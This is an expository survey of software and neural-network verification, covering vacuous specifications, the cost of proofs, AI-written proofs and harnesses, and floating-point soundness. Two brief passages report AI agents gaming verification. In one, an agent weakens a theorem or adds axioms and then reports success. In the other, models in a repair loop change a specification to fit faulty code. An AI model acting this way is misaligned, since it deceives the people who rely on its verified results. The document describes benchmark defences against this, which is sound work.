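Proof assistants and verified compilers make the trusted base smaller, which is a good defence against bugs in the tools. Such bugs do occur, and some cause wrong verdicts on neural network code. But most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications, connecting code and scripts. These typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of a trusted base that also contained a verifier and an operating system. The researchers concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so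 they may have missed bugs in the larger components. Still, their results suggest testing the places where verified code connects to the rest of the system, and the test tools they built for this can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Some proofs also assume ideal arithmetic, which bounded model checking normally does not. Bentley's proof of binary search assumed that the computed midpoint was the exact average of two numbers, but their sum can overflow. A deductive verifier can avoid this mistake if its user models the numbers as fixed-width integers.

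### When contradictory assumptions make everything pass

The x86_64 harness is an example of vacuous success, in which a check passes because no execution satisfies its assumptions. If the assumptions contradict each other, no values satisfy them, so the solver cannot find a counterexample and the tool reports success whatever the property is.

Suppose an engineer limits the array sum to 655 entries, each between 0 and 100. To focus on arrays that come close to overflowing, the engineer also assumes that the entries sum to more than 65,535, forgetting that 655 such entries can sum to at most 65,500. No array satisfies these assumptions, so the overflow check passes at every bound. A check that the total is always 7 would also pass, and a deductive verifier would accept both claims.

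Deductive verification can catch a contradiction in a function's precondition. The verifier reports a problem as soon as it checks a caller that can actually reach the call, because that caller cannot satisfy the precondition. This safeguard does not cover a harness or a program's outermost function, because neither has callers.

Priya (2021), in *Bounded Model Checking of Industrial Code*, found vacuous checks in Amazon's C Common library, whose original verification with CBMC had turned up 83 problems. Priya and colleagues adapted its harnesses to another bounded checker, SeaHorn. They found no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications, including this one, in simplified form:

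```c
assume(0 <= b && b <= 10);
if (a < (b - 5) && a >= (b + 5)) {
    assert(c > 0);
}
```

No number is both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5, so no execution reaches the assertion. Amazon's coverage reports had not revealed this error, which may have been there for years. In another case, a simplified stand-in for a hash table's delete function did not reduce the count of entries. After Priya's team reported its findings, Amazon reviewed its harnesses and fixed many similar errors.

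SeaHorn detected the unreachable assertion by checking whether any execution could reach it. In most tools, a user can do the same by replacing the assertion with one that always fails. If the check still passes, no execution reaches that point. Compilers can interfere with this method by deleting an unreachable assertion before the checker sees it, or by duplicating code so that one copy of an assertion is unreachable for harmless reasons.

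Coverage reports are a cruder test, but they can reveal bad assumptions. Amusuo and colleagues examined a harness written by FreeRTOS engineers that executed less than 11% of the code it was supposed to check. The harness assumed a packet length that was never valid.

Reachability and coverage checks would miss the mistake in s2n-tls because executions do reach the faulty assertion, but mutating the code would reveal it. Suppose a mutant of the function stores only lo and drops hi. When hi is 0, the stored number is still right, and when hi is anything else, the faulty assertion passes regardless. The check therefore accepts an incorrect function, which shows that the specification is too weak. A mutant that overwrites r would similarly expose the weakness of the contract in mlkem-native.

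Each mutant requires another run of the check. This is practical for most of the artifacts in the study by Kolyakov and colleagues, since the median run took 0.62 seconds. Results from mutants are harder to interpret in deductive verification. If a proof still succeeds on a mutant that behaves differently, the specification permits both behaviours. But if the proof fails, it may only be because the old invariant no longer fits the mutated code.

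Independently checked certificates guard against errors in the solver. Many SAT solvers can record the steps they used to show that a formula has no solution, and a much smaller program can then check each step. The witnesses in the software verification competition serve a similar purpose for whole verifiers. But a certificate does not guard against a bad specification. For the array sum with the contradictory assumption, a solver could produce a valid certificate that the total is always 7.

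## What a full proof costs, and how far AI lowers the price

A bad specification can undermine both a proof and a bounded check, so that risk is a poor reason to prefer one to the other. Engineers mostly chose between them based on the effort required. Language models now write much of the material for both methods, so we need to ask again whether a proof for all inputs is worth the effort.

### What people used to pay

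The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) puts the proofs connecting the kernel's specifications to its code at around 165,000 lines of Isabelle, and the whole development at some 200,000, or about 23 lines for each line of C. Estimates of the labour range from 20 person-years to 22, the figure in *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). CompCert has a lower ratio of proof to code, with 32,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of compiler.

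Verifying larger projects may take disproportionately more work. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other big Isabelle developments which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement proved. Proofs also need maintenance. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, re-verification took around a person-year. With tools like Dafny, users don't have to write most of the proof text, but the solvers can be unreliable. Renaming a variable can make a solver time out on a proof it found the day before. Engineers on a verified authorization system at Amazon reported that such failures delayed deployments.

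Harnesses take much less labour than full proofs. A newcomer at Amazon checked 1,500 lines of operating-system code in a month. At that rate, a program the size of seL4 would take about six months, roughly a fortieth of the labour that seL4's proof took.

However, the two efforts produced different guarantees. Amazon's harnesses mostly check individual functions for out-of-bounds memory access and overflow, sometimes only on data up to a certain size. The seL4 proof establishes what every system call does, in runs of any length, with all the functions working on the same memory. Most of the extra labour probably went into proving this stronger property rather than removing the bound. Two short invariants were enough to remove the bound in the array sum, whereas the seL4 team had to prove exactly how the kernel behaves. A team that wanted only memory safety for all inputs could expect to do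 much less work.

### Propose, check, repair

A language model usually writes invariants and proofs by proposing a candidate, then repeatedly running the verifier, reading the error and making repairs. If it first proposed the weak invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n for the array sum, the verifier would report an impossible total of 65,500 after three entries, and the model could then add 0 ≤ total ≤ 100·i.

A wrong proposal only wastes time, because a correct verifier rejects it. No such test exists for a specification, because it should match an intention or a paragraph of English. If the model also wrote the postcondition and required only total ≥ 0, the verifier would accept a program that always returns 0.

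The verifier also has to check the text that people think it is checking. An agent allowed to edit the whole project can weaken the theorem or add an axiom that makes it trivial. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of using coding agents to write verified security software in SPARK, describes an agent that got around a weak check and reported success. Benchmark designers now guard against this by copying only the agent's permitted changes into a clean version of the project and rejecting proofs that rely on new axioms.

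Earlier systems gave the model a narrow job, such as predicting the next proof step. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) instead gives Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, a whole lemma to prove in Rocq without prescribing the method. Donaldson, who moved from formal methods to random testing because formal methods would not scale, dates the change in what models can prove to late 2025. Mathematicians have seen the change too. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists AI-written work that includes a new bound in a problem about the zeta function, with a proof in Lean, and a 91,000-line verified library on the gaps between primes.

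### How well models prove programs correct

DafnyBench takes working Dafny programs, removes their invariants and assertions, and asks a model to restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the program. In the original 2024 study, the best model succeeded on about 68% of the programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a re-evaluation with newer models, in which the best model succeeded on about 89%, and about 96% were solved by at least one model. The benchmark has little room left to measure progress, but it doesn't test whether a model can write the program or the specification, since both are provided.

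Writing the program as well is harder. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that wrote Dafny solutions to competitive-programming problems and verified 52 of 100 of medium difficulty. The researchers then compiled those 52 to Python and ran the original tests. Six passed, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. So no verified program failed by giving a wrong answer, but most were useless as contest entries, since proving the right answer does nothing to make a program fast. (Compiling to Python may account for some of the slowness.)

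*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a Lean benchmark that tests whole projects instead of single functions. It contains 43 repositories translated into Lean, 30 from Python and 13 from code already written for Dafny, Verus or Rocq. Across the benchmark, agents receive 743 function signatures and 2,705 specifications, and in the main test they have to write both the code and the proofs. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification. As of August 2026, the best of four frontier-model configurations solved 27 of the 43 projects, and for ten projects no configuration succeeded even when given the code.

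The failures were concentrated in properties that involve several modules. Agents tried to prove each specification separately, whereas an experienced human prover would first build a set of shared lemmas. The agents also sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The rules allow this, but AxDafny's results suggest how much slower the resulting program can be.

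Verus benchmarks have also moved to larger programs. Ye and colleagues describe one with 755 proof tasks from four Rust projects and another with 849 from eight, though both supply the finished code. Vericoding, the largest collection listed in *P³* (2026), has 12,504 specifications across Dafny, Verus and Lean.

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a scheduler that aims to reduce the cost of each proof by sharing lemmas between proofs and choosing which specialist agent to run next. It cost up to 30.9% less than its strongest rival on problems that both systems solved.

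### A verified kernel for under $3,000

Specialists can already do more with the same kind of model than the benchmarks show. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes what is probably the largest program proof written mainly by AI. The program is xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, and Claude Code wrote the proofs.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
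|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof development | about 200,000 lines of Isabelle | about 1.6 million lines of Rocq |
| Labour | 20 to 22 person-years | two researchers, 102 days |
| Re-proving after a change | about a person-year for one feature | median of 35 minutes of agent time |

The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented some large machines. The last row makes xv6 look slightly better than it should, because many of its 26 updates were small. The longest update took 12 hours.

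The xv6 proof covers more than the seL4 proof in some respects and less in others. It applies to the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and it allows for several processor cores running at once and for power failures at any moment. But its main theorem concerns what may appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the system may print "hello world" or one of a few permitted errors. The theorem does not guarantee that anything will appear and, unlike the later seL4 proofs, does not rule out one process learning another's data.

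AI has not made proofs shorter. The agents wrote 1.27 million of the 1.6 million lines, and tools generated the rest. The agents' share is about 190 lines for each line of the kernel, though some of them concern user programs such as the shell. The agents often spelled out an argument in full where a human prover would have used an automatic search, because Rocq checks the longer version faster. Nobody has to read these lines, since Rocq checks the whole development in about 81 minutes.

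Kaashoek and Zeldovich still did the design themselves. Most of the 6,058 prompts they typed were as short as "finish the consoleintr proof", but in the long ones they chose the abstractions and rejected bad ones. They also set out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications. A team without their knowledge of kernels and proofs would probably have higher costs.

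The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. One of them resembles the overflow in the array sum. Creating enough links to a single file made a counter wrap around to a negative number, and deleting a link then crashed the kernel.

To know what the theorem means, someone has to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and a processor model several times longer. Rocq cannot check these against the real machine, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator and two other implementations of the processor, and found 35 discrepancies with their model. In one, their disk model carried out requests in order, whereas the emulated disk could reorder them. A proof based on the old model would have been valid but would not have covered some of the disk's real behavior. They corrected the model and had to revise the proof.

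*The Prover Is the Judge* estimates that agents cut the price of verified security software by a factor of roughly 20 to 40.

### Harnesses and contracts written by AI

The same models can write harnesses, and here they have already found bugs in widely used software. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, present BMC-Agent, which puts language models around an existing bounded checker, usually CBMC. (Kroening and Cordeiro, who helped to develop CBMC and ESBMC, are among the authors.)

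In the BMC-Agent paper's example, a function reads four bytes from a pointer without checking anything. The language model first generates the precondition that the pointer is not null. CBMC finds a counterexample in which the pointer is valid but fewer than four bytes follow it. BMC-Agent then checks whether any caller in the program can pass such a pointer. If one can, this may be a real bug. Otherwise, the model strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the solver checks that the known callers satisfy it. CBMC then proves the function safe, and BMC-Agent uses the contract in place of the function's code when it checks the callers.

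The main difficulty is false alarms. The researchers ran BMC-Agent on 600 functions of VibeOS, an operating system written largely by AI. CBMC produced 3,670 counterexamples, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups. BMC-Agent then checked the callers, ran the suspected failures as real programs and asked a model whether each was realistic, which left 43 reports. Manual review confirmed 21. An engineer would have wasted time on about half of the reports, which is tolerable if each takes minutes to dismiss. Running the models cost an estimated $90, or 15 cents a function.

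By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues had proposed from BMC-Agent's findings. The researchers also count 68 defects in eleven other projects, though most of these are based on their own review. On a set of 29 faulty Linux driver programs, CBMC alone reached the error in 10 and BMC-Agent in 18. On Amazon's C Common library, where harnesses already existed and CBMC did well, the agents made no difference.

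In *AutoSOUP*, Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues (2026) return to the four embedded operating systems in which Amusuo's team had earlier reintroduced old vulnerabilities. AutoSOUP automates the choices that went wrong in the human-written harnesses. It selects the source files to include, raises the bound only on loops that affect a memory access, and checks each assumption about the inputs against the code that calls the function. In its standard setting, it exposed 40 of 60 known vulnerabilities. A general coding agent, given the goal but no method, exposed 17. It missed the rest mainly because its harnesses did not work, took too long to check, or made assumptions that ruled out the bug.

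AutoSOUP also found 20 new vulnerabilities. It reported 63 possible violations in one setting and 99 in the other, but the researchers reviewed only some of them, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. A harness cost about $3 and took a little over two hours to generate. At that price, the 1,500 lines that took a person a month at Amazon would cost about $36 in model time, plus the hours someone spends reading the reports.

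KaPilot (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) writes contracts for unsafe Rust functions and checks them with Kani. It works mainly from the documentation, because a contract derived from faulty code tends to inherit the fault. The researchers tested it on 54 Rust standard library functions for which experts had already written contracts. With GPT-5, 48 of the generated contracts passed Kani, at about 41 cents a function, but 17 of those were incomplete or vacuous. For example, the contract for a function that gives a pointer a new address required only that the result not be null, not that it have the requested address. The tests measured contract quality, not the number of bugs found.

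Language models can also help remove the bound from a bounded checker. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes VerIbMC, which looks for loop invariants so that ESBMC can prove results for any number of iterations without unrolling the loop. VerIbMC first compares pairs of variables and constants, without using a language model, and keeps the relations that ESBMC can prove inductive. If these are not enough, a model proposes more. VerIbMC splits each proposal into parts, keeps the parts that hold and sends the verdicts back to the model. With an open-weight model on a single local machine, it solved 431 of 499 benchmark problems, 75 of them without calling the model. It reports "unknown" when it runs out of attempts.

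### Whether generated specifications match their requirements

KaPilot's 17 poor contracts are an example of a general problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied it in October 2026, in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 500 correct and 903 incorrect C solutions to 500 programming-contest problems. Each model received the text of a problem and a solution, with no hint that the solution might be wrong, and wrote a contract and invariants for Frama-C. If the specification is faithful to the problem, Frama-C should reject an incorrect solution. The table gives the results for the incorrect solutions.

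| Model | Faithful specification | Faulty program accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26%) | 33 (4%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 (25%) | 83 (9%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 (24%) | 69 (8%) |

The specifications in the last column are the dangerous ones. Some were too weak to catch the error, but more described what the faulty code did instead of what the problem asked for. The remaining programs, about two-thirds of the total, got specifications that had syntax errors, were wrong in some other way or could not be classified.

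A quarter is probably too low for current models. The researchers had switched off the models' thinking mode, and they classified most specifications automatically by running test cases. When people checked 50 of GPT-5.5's specifications by hand, they judged 15 correct, while the automatic method found 7. But the rate may be lower for industrial requirements, which are longer and less precise than contest problems.

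The results on correct solutions show why a high pass rate can mislead. Frama-C verified 23% of the specifications that models wrote from the code alone, but only 18% when the models were also given the problem's text. In one case the code returned 2n(n − 1) + 1, and GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition requiring the result to equal that same formula. The proof was immediate, but it did not show that the code solved the problem. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem's text, which defines a shape step by step, it wrote a recursive definition that was closer to the requirement, but the solvers could not carry out the induction it needed.

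The repair loop can make this worse. If the code is wrong, the proof should fail, but a model told to fix the failure may change the specification to fit the code. With repeated repair, the two weaker models in this study wrote faithful specifications for more of the faulty programs, while GPT-5.5 did so for slightly fewer. An informal method was far better at distinguishing correct programs from faulty ones. On a subset of the programs, GPT-5.5 reasoning in ordinary English accepted 88% of the correct solutions and 6% of the faulty ones.

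In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) propose that one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and that another judge whether the translation matches the requirement. This should catch a contract that only restates the code, but the judge can be wrong, so the check is far less certain than a proof checker. Defects of this kind occurred in the SPARK project, where an encoder was correct for only one set of parameters and a key derivation with transposed values passed every proof obligation.

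### Cheaper proofs or cheaper bounded checks

The xv6 proof is the best argument that engineers no longer need to settle for bounded checks. It removes the old objections to both writing a full proof and maintaining it, at least when experts are verifying a small program. *AI with Authority* goes further and argues that machine-checked proof becomes essential to productivity, because AI produces code faster than people can tell whether to trust it.

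Bounded checking was already cheaper than full proof, and its price has fallen too. BMC-Agent checked 600 functions of VibeOS in about 14 hours of running time. This cost about $90, compared with nearly $3,000 for xv6, and no one had to specify what VibeOS should do, since memory safety and overflow checks come with the tool. This matters most for large projects, where most of the code has no harnesses.

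AI cannot make the solver's problem smaller. Donaldson doubts that it fundamentally changes the limits of automatic verification, but writing a proof seems to him more like programming, which models are good at. For Euclid's algorithm, a model can write the harness in seconds, but Kani still has to analyze 93 divisions of 64-bit numbers. The same model could write the short inductive proof instead. For loops like this one, and for data of unlimited size, stopping at a bound is getting hard to justify when developers can ask a model for an invariant.

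For most existing software, though, cheap harnesses seem a better use of the next hundred dollars. They produce failing runs that a maintainer can confirm, and a wrong contract often shows up as a false alarm. A full proof of a program's behavior is worth paying for once someone has written down what the program should do and is willing to check that specification by hand, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6.

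## Networks that run once: the mathematical function or the running code

For ordinary programs, the choice between a bounded check and a deductive proof turns largely on loops and data that have no natural limit. A feedforward network, which passes its input through each layer once, has neither. Its shape fixes how often each loop in its code runs, so a bounded checker can unroll them all and nobody has to find an invariant. (Recurrent networks are harder.)

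Because a feedforward network runs once, a bounded check of it is a proof if the check finishes. Researchers disagree about what to check. Neural network verifiers check the network as a mathematical function over the real numbers, with exact arithmetic. Software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC check the program that actually runs, which rounds almost every result to 32 bits or fewer.

### Bounding and splitting

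The simplest way for a neural network verifier to start is to work out, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit can take over the input region. Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The claim is that y ≤ 1, which is true because y is the absolute value of x. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges proves only that y ≤ 2, because it allows both units to reach 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Separate limits on i and on the total failed for the array sum for much the same reason.

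The verifier can now split the problem according to whether the first ReLU is active, meaning that its input is positive:

- If x ≥ 0, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls under one of these cases, so together they prove the claim. For larger networks, verifiers repeat the procedure, which is known as branch and bound:

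1. Bound the outputs over the current region.
2. If the bounds satisfy the property, this region is finished.
3. If they don't, search the region for a counterexample, and stop if the search finds one.
4. Otherwise pick a ReLU whose input could still have either sign, or cut the input region in two, and treat each half as a new problem.

Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. The leading tools therefore carry linear formulas through the network instead of pairs of numbers. When the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. For the example this gives

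y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels and the claim follows without any split. But the line is loose in the middle, giving 1/2 at z = 0 where the ReLU gives 0. In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer, and the verifier has to split.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2025 and 2026, refines this. A ReLU also needs a line below it, and any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. The tool tightens the bounds as far as it can by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. The β part of the method includes the conditions from earlier splits when calculating the bounds. The tool runs all of this on a graphics processor (GPU), which can handle many subproblems at once.

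### How the splits multiply

A network with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2^n cases. Each case fixes every ReLU as active or inactive, which makes the network linear, so linear programming can settle it quickly. Finding a case that contains a counterexample is the hard part, and it can be as hard as SAT because a small network can encode a Boolean formula.

Take "(p or q) and (not p or r)" and suppose that each input is 0 or 1. ReLU(1 − p − q) is 1 when the first clause is false and 0 when it is true. ReLU(p − r) does the same for the second clause. The output

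1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) − ReLU(p − r)

is therefore 1 exactly when the whole formula is true. Real inputs can also be fractions, so the network needs a second output that adds up p − ReLU(2p − 1) and the same expression for q and r. Between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at the two ends. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the first output can be 1 while the second is 0 would also be a fast algorithm for SAT, which is NP-complete.

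Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof of this kind in 2017 together with Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks that delays splitting as long as possible. Manino and colleagues point out a slip in that proof. The condition meant to push each input towards 0 or 1 also holds for every number in between. They repair it with the expression p − ReLU(2p − 1), so the conclusion stands.

The early test case was ACAS Xu, a family of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition gave tools 116 seconds per question on the same networks.

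### How far network verifiers reach

VNN-COMP has compared network verifiers every year since 2020. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Thirteen tools took part, and these are five of them:

| Tool | Questions settled | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
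| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Two people at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, with Claude Code in two months. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so splitting and the other refinements help mainly with proofs.

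α,β-CROWN left 209 questions open. The track included 400 questions about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, so even if every failure fell there, the tool settled at least 191 of them. That is a long way from 300 ReLUs.

Verifying neural networks is also some way from routine. One benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' report uses six image classifiers trained to make robustness easy to prove. The benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs. One of the six classifiers labels 84% of small colour photographs correctly, but it is provably right on only 66% when each colour value may change by up to 2/255. A wider version of the same network labels 85% correctly, but it is provably right on only 60%, and the verifier timed out on 14% of the images.

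### What exact arithmetic leaves out

SoftSign is an activation function that some networks use because it is cheap to compute. It divides x by 1 + |x|. Over the real numbers it never decreases: a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic this is false, and Manino and colleagues give a pair of inputs that shows it:

- SoftSign(15) = 0.9375
- SoftSign(15.00000286102294921875) = 0.937499940395355224609375

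The larger input gives the smaller output because floating-point numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it. The larger input is three steps above 15. Adding 1 gives an exact sum just above 16, halfway between two representable numbers, and the machine rounds it up. This makes the denominator slightly too large, so the computed quotient is one step below 0.9375. The exact quotient is about 0.93750001.

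A network verifier that works over the reals would correctly prove that the mathematical SoftSign function is non-decreasing, but the proof would not apply to the code, whose output can drop as the input increases. The drop is only about six parts in a hundred million, and whether errors that small can grow into a wrong decision depends on how later layers process them. Manino and colleagues argue that this is a reason to check the whole implementation, and recall that a faulty number conversion once destroyed a $370 million rocket in flight.

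Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic. The expression 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 0 when computed from left to right, because the machine rounds the first sum back to 2^53, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 is 1. A GPU that adds thousands of products in parallel may use a different order each time, so a deployed network can have several possible outputs for one input.

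Many network verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but not in the deployed network's. They round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the range they report is certain to contain the exact result. In the example, a verifier that used the second order would report the range from 1 to 1, which contains the exact result but not the 0 that a machine using the first order would produce. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds that are sound for the real-valued function need not be sound for the network as deployed. With networks built for the purpose, they could mislead every verifier they tested in this way. Running the verifier in higher precision would not help, because it would still be analysing the real-valued function instead of the deployed network.

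It is less clear how much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The best evidence is a by-product of work by Manino and colleagues, who translated small networks from VNN-COMP into C and replayed the counterexamples that network verifiers had found over the reals. Of 208 properties with counterexamples, 206 also failed in the C code, so rounding seldom changed the outcome for violations. There is no such replay for a proof, and one would expect rounding to cause errors when a proof holds by only a tiny margin.

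While judging results in 2025, the competition's organisers noticed that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one strict and one with a tolerance of a millionth. An accepted counterexample counts as a wrong answer for every tool that claimed to have proved the property. With the tolerance, wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for the tool CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

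Under the more careful 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the precondition exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of a standard program. If that output breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that proved the property lose none. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on numerical details of how the network runs.

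### Software verifiers on network code

A software verifier avoids this gap by reasoning about the C code with its actual arithmetic. ESBMC's developers had tried this on networks written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, and later on quantized networks, which store their numbers in fewer bits. Early results were mixed, with the tools timing out more often than network verifiers and sometimes giving wrong answers.

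To measure the problem, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with assertions, 450 safe and 462 unsafe. The programs range from single mathematical functions, through layers with two to ten entries, to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers know the right answer for most programs because they either tried every 32-bit input or constructed the network to have a known answer. For 125 safe programs taken from VNN-COMP, they had to rely on the results of network verifiers, which assumed real-number arithmetic.

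Eight software verifiers ran for up to 900 seconds on each program, using the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP. On average, a verifier gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC came second, with 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones.

The averages conceal a sharp drop between the parts of a network and the whole:

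| | Functions and single layers (201 programs) | Whole networks (711 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 114 correct, 73 wrong | 257 correct, 48 wrong |
| ESBMC | 124 correct, 0 wrong | 38 correct, 0 wrong |
| Average of all eight tools | 30% correct, 10% wrong | 5% correct, 1% wrong |

ESBMC solved 72 of the 86 single layers, but few whole networks beyond the very smallest. In one group of 108 programs, it solved 16, ten of which had only four units per layer. For every wider network it solved, it found a counterexample rather than a proof. On the networks from VNN-COMP, which have two or three hidden layers of 32 to 256 units, CBMC was the only tool to return any correct verdicts, with 80 out of 331.

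The arithmetic explains much of this. A network verifier represents a weighted sum as one linear formula, however many terms it has. A bit-precise checker needs a circuit for each floating-point multiplication and addition, including its rounding, and a layer that connects 64 units to 64 others has 4,096 multiplications. Rounding also breaks the cancellation that proved y ≤ 1 above without a split.

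All of CBMC's wrong verdicts were false alarms. Many came from mathematical functions such as tanh and exp. The C99 standard leaves their accuracy to whoever writes the library, so CBMC let most of them return any value, or any value in a plausible range, and then reported violations that no real library would cause. Adding the source code of a real mathematical library reduced the false alarms from 121 to 25, while the correct verdicts fell only from 371 to 354. ESBMC and some other tools solved fewer programs with the library included because they had more code to analyse.

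False alarms are less harmful than false proofs here, because CBMC prints the inputs that supposedly violate the assertion and an engineer can run the network on them. When Manino and colleagues did this with some of CBMC's counterexamples, the assertion held. A false proof comes with no inputs to test. Another tool, PeSCo, made this kind of error when it declared ten faulty programs safe.

### The fault in ESBMC

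ESBMC's clean record is recent. Manino and colleagues, who all work on ESBMC, also ran its older versions on the benchmark:

| ESBMC version | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The jump in 2022 was mostly due to a bug. The tool had begun to declare far more programs safe, 584 out of 912, but 234 of those were unsafe. The developers traced the increase to a mistake in their implementation of k-induction, an algorithm that programs without open-ended loops do not need. The mistake went unnoticed until they released the first version of the benchmark in 2023, which had known answers. Much of the tool's apparent success in those two years was luck, because about half of the programs are safe and a tool that calls most programs safe will often be right.

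The 2026 version again made no mistakes, but it solved fewer programs than either predecessor and timed out on nearly all the rest. That same year, ESBMC took second place in the SV-COMP category that includes these programs. A high rank in that category is evidently a poor predictor of how well a tool will do on network code.

### Scale, arithmetic, or some of each

For now, anyone who wants a guarantee about a complete network of any substantial size has to use a network verifier and accept its assumption that arithmetic is exact, because software verifiers are too slow. The claim that software verifiers check "the code that runs" holds for a microcontroller, where one compiled C program performs the operations in one order. Manino and colleagues had microcontrollers in mind and generated their C code with tools made for them. A network on a GPU has no such single program, and a proof about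 one C version would not cover the other orders in which the hardware may add numbers.

Today it is more sensible to use a software verifier on parts of a network than on the whole. SoftSign's fault shows up in a one-line function, and the tools can handle many functions and layers of that size. An engineer can also use a network verifier to check the whole network's mathematical function, and replay any counterexample on the deployed network.

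These checks do not prove that the deployed network behaves like the exact function, because they do not bound the total rounding error. In principle, a large enough margin between class scores would solve this. If the code computes every score to within e of its exact value, and the exact function's winning class leads by more than 2e over the whole input region, the code must pick the same class. Network verifiers can prove such a lead, but it is hard to find an e that is both guaranteed and small enough to be useful.

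The standard model of floating-point arithmetic says that each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is no larger than a known tiny constant. *TAO* (2025) uses this to bound the error of each operator in a network, such as a matrix multiplication, separately. It does not carry the bounds from one operator to the next, which it calls impractical for deep models. Worst-case errors grow as later layers multiply them, even though actual errors partly cancel. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) aims for guarantees about the rounded computation using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change with its input.

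PyRAT's developers say that their verifier, which came third in the 2026 competition, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Szász and colleagues' result is a reason to ask exactly what this claim covers. If it means that the bounds contain the exact result despite the verifier's own rounding, it does not account for rounding in the deployed network. VNN-COMP's organisers eventually want to require tools to produce checkable proofs, but these would not account for that rounding either if they were still about real numbers.

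Manino and colleagues want to add branch and bound and linear bounds, adapted to floating-point arithmetic, to software verifiers. The alternative is to change the network to use fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of digits after the point. Additions are then exact unless they overflow, and their order makes no difference. Szász and colleagues mention this as a way to get verification that holds in deployment, because the remaining rounding errors have a known limit. However, the people who deploy the network would have to give up floating-point hardware.

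## Networks that run again and again: unrolling or invariants

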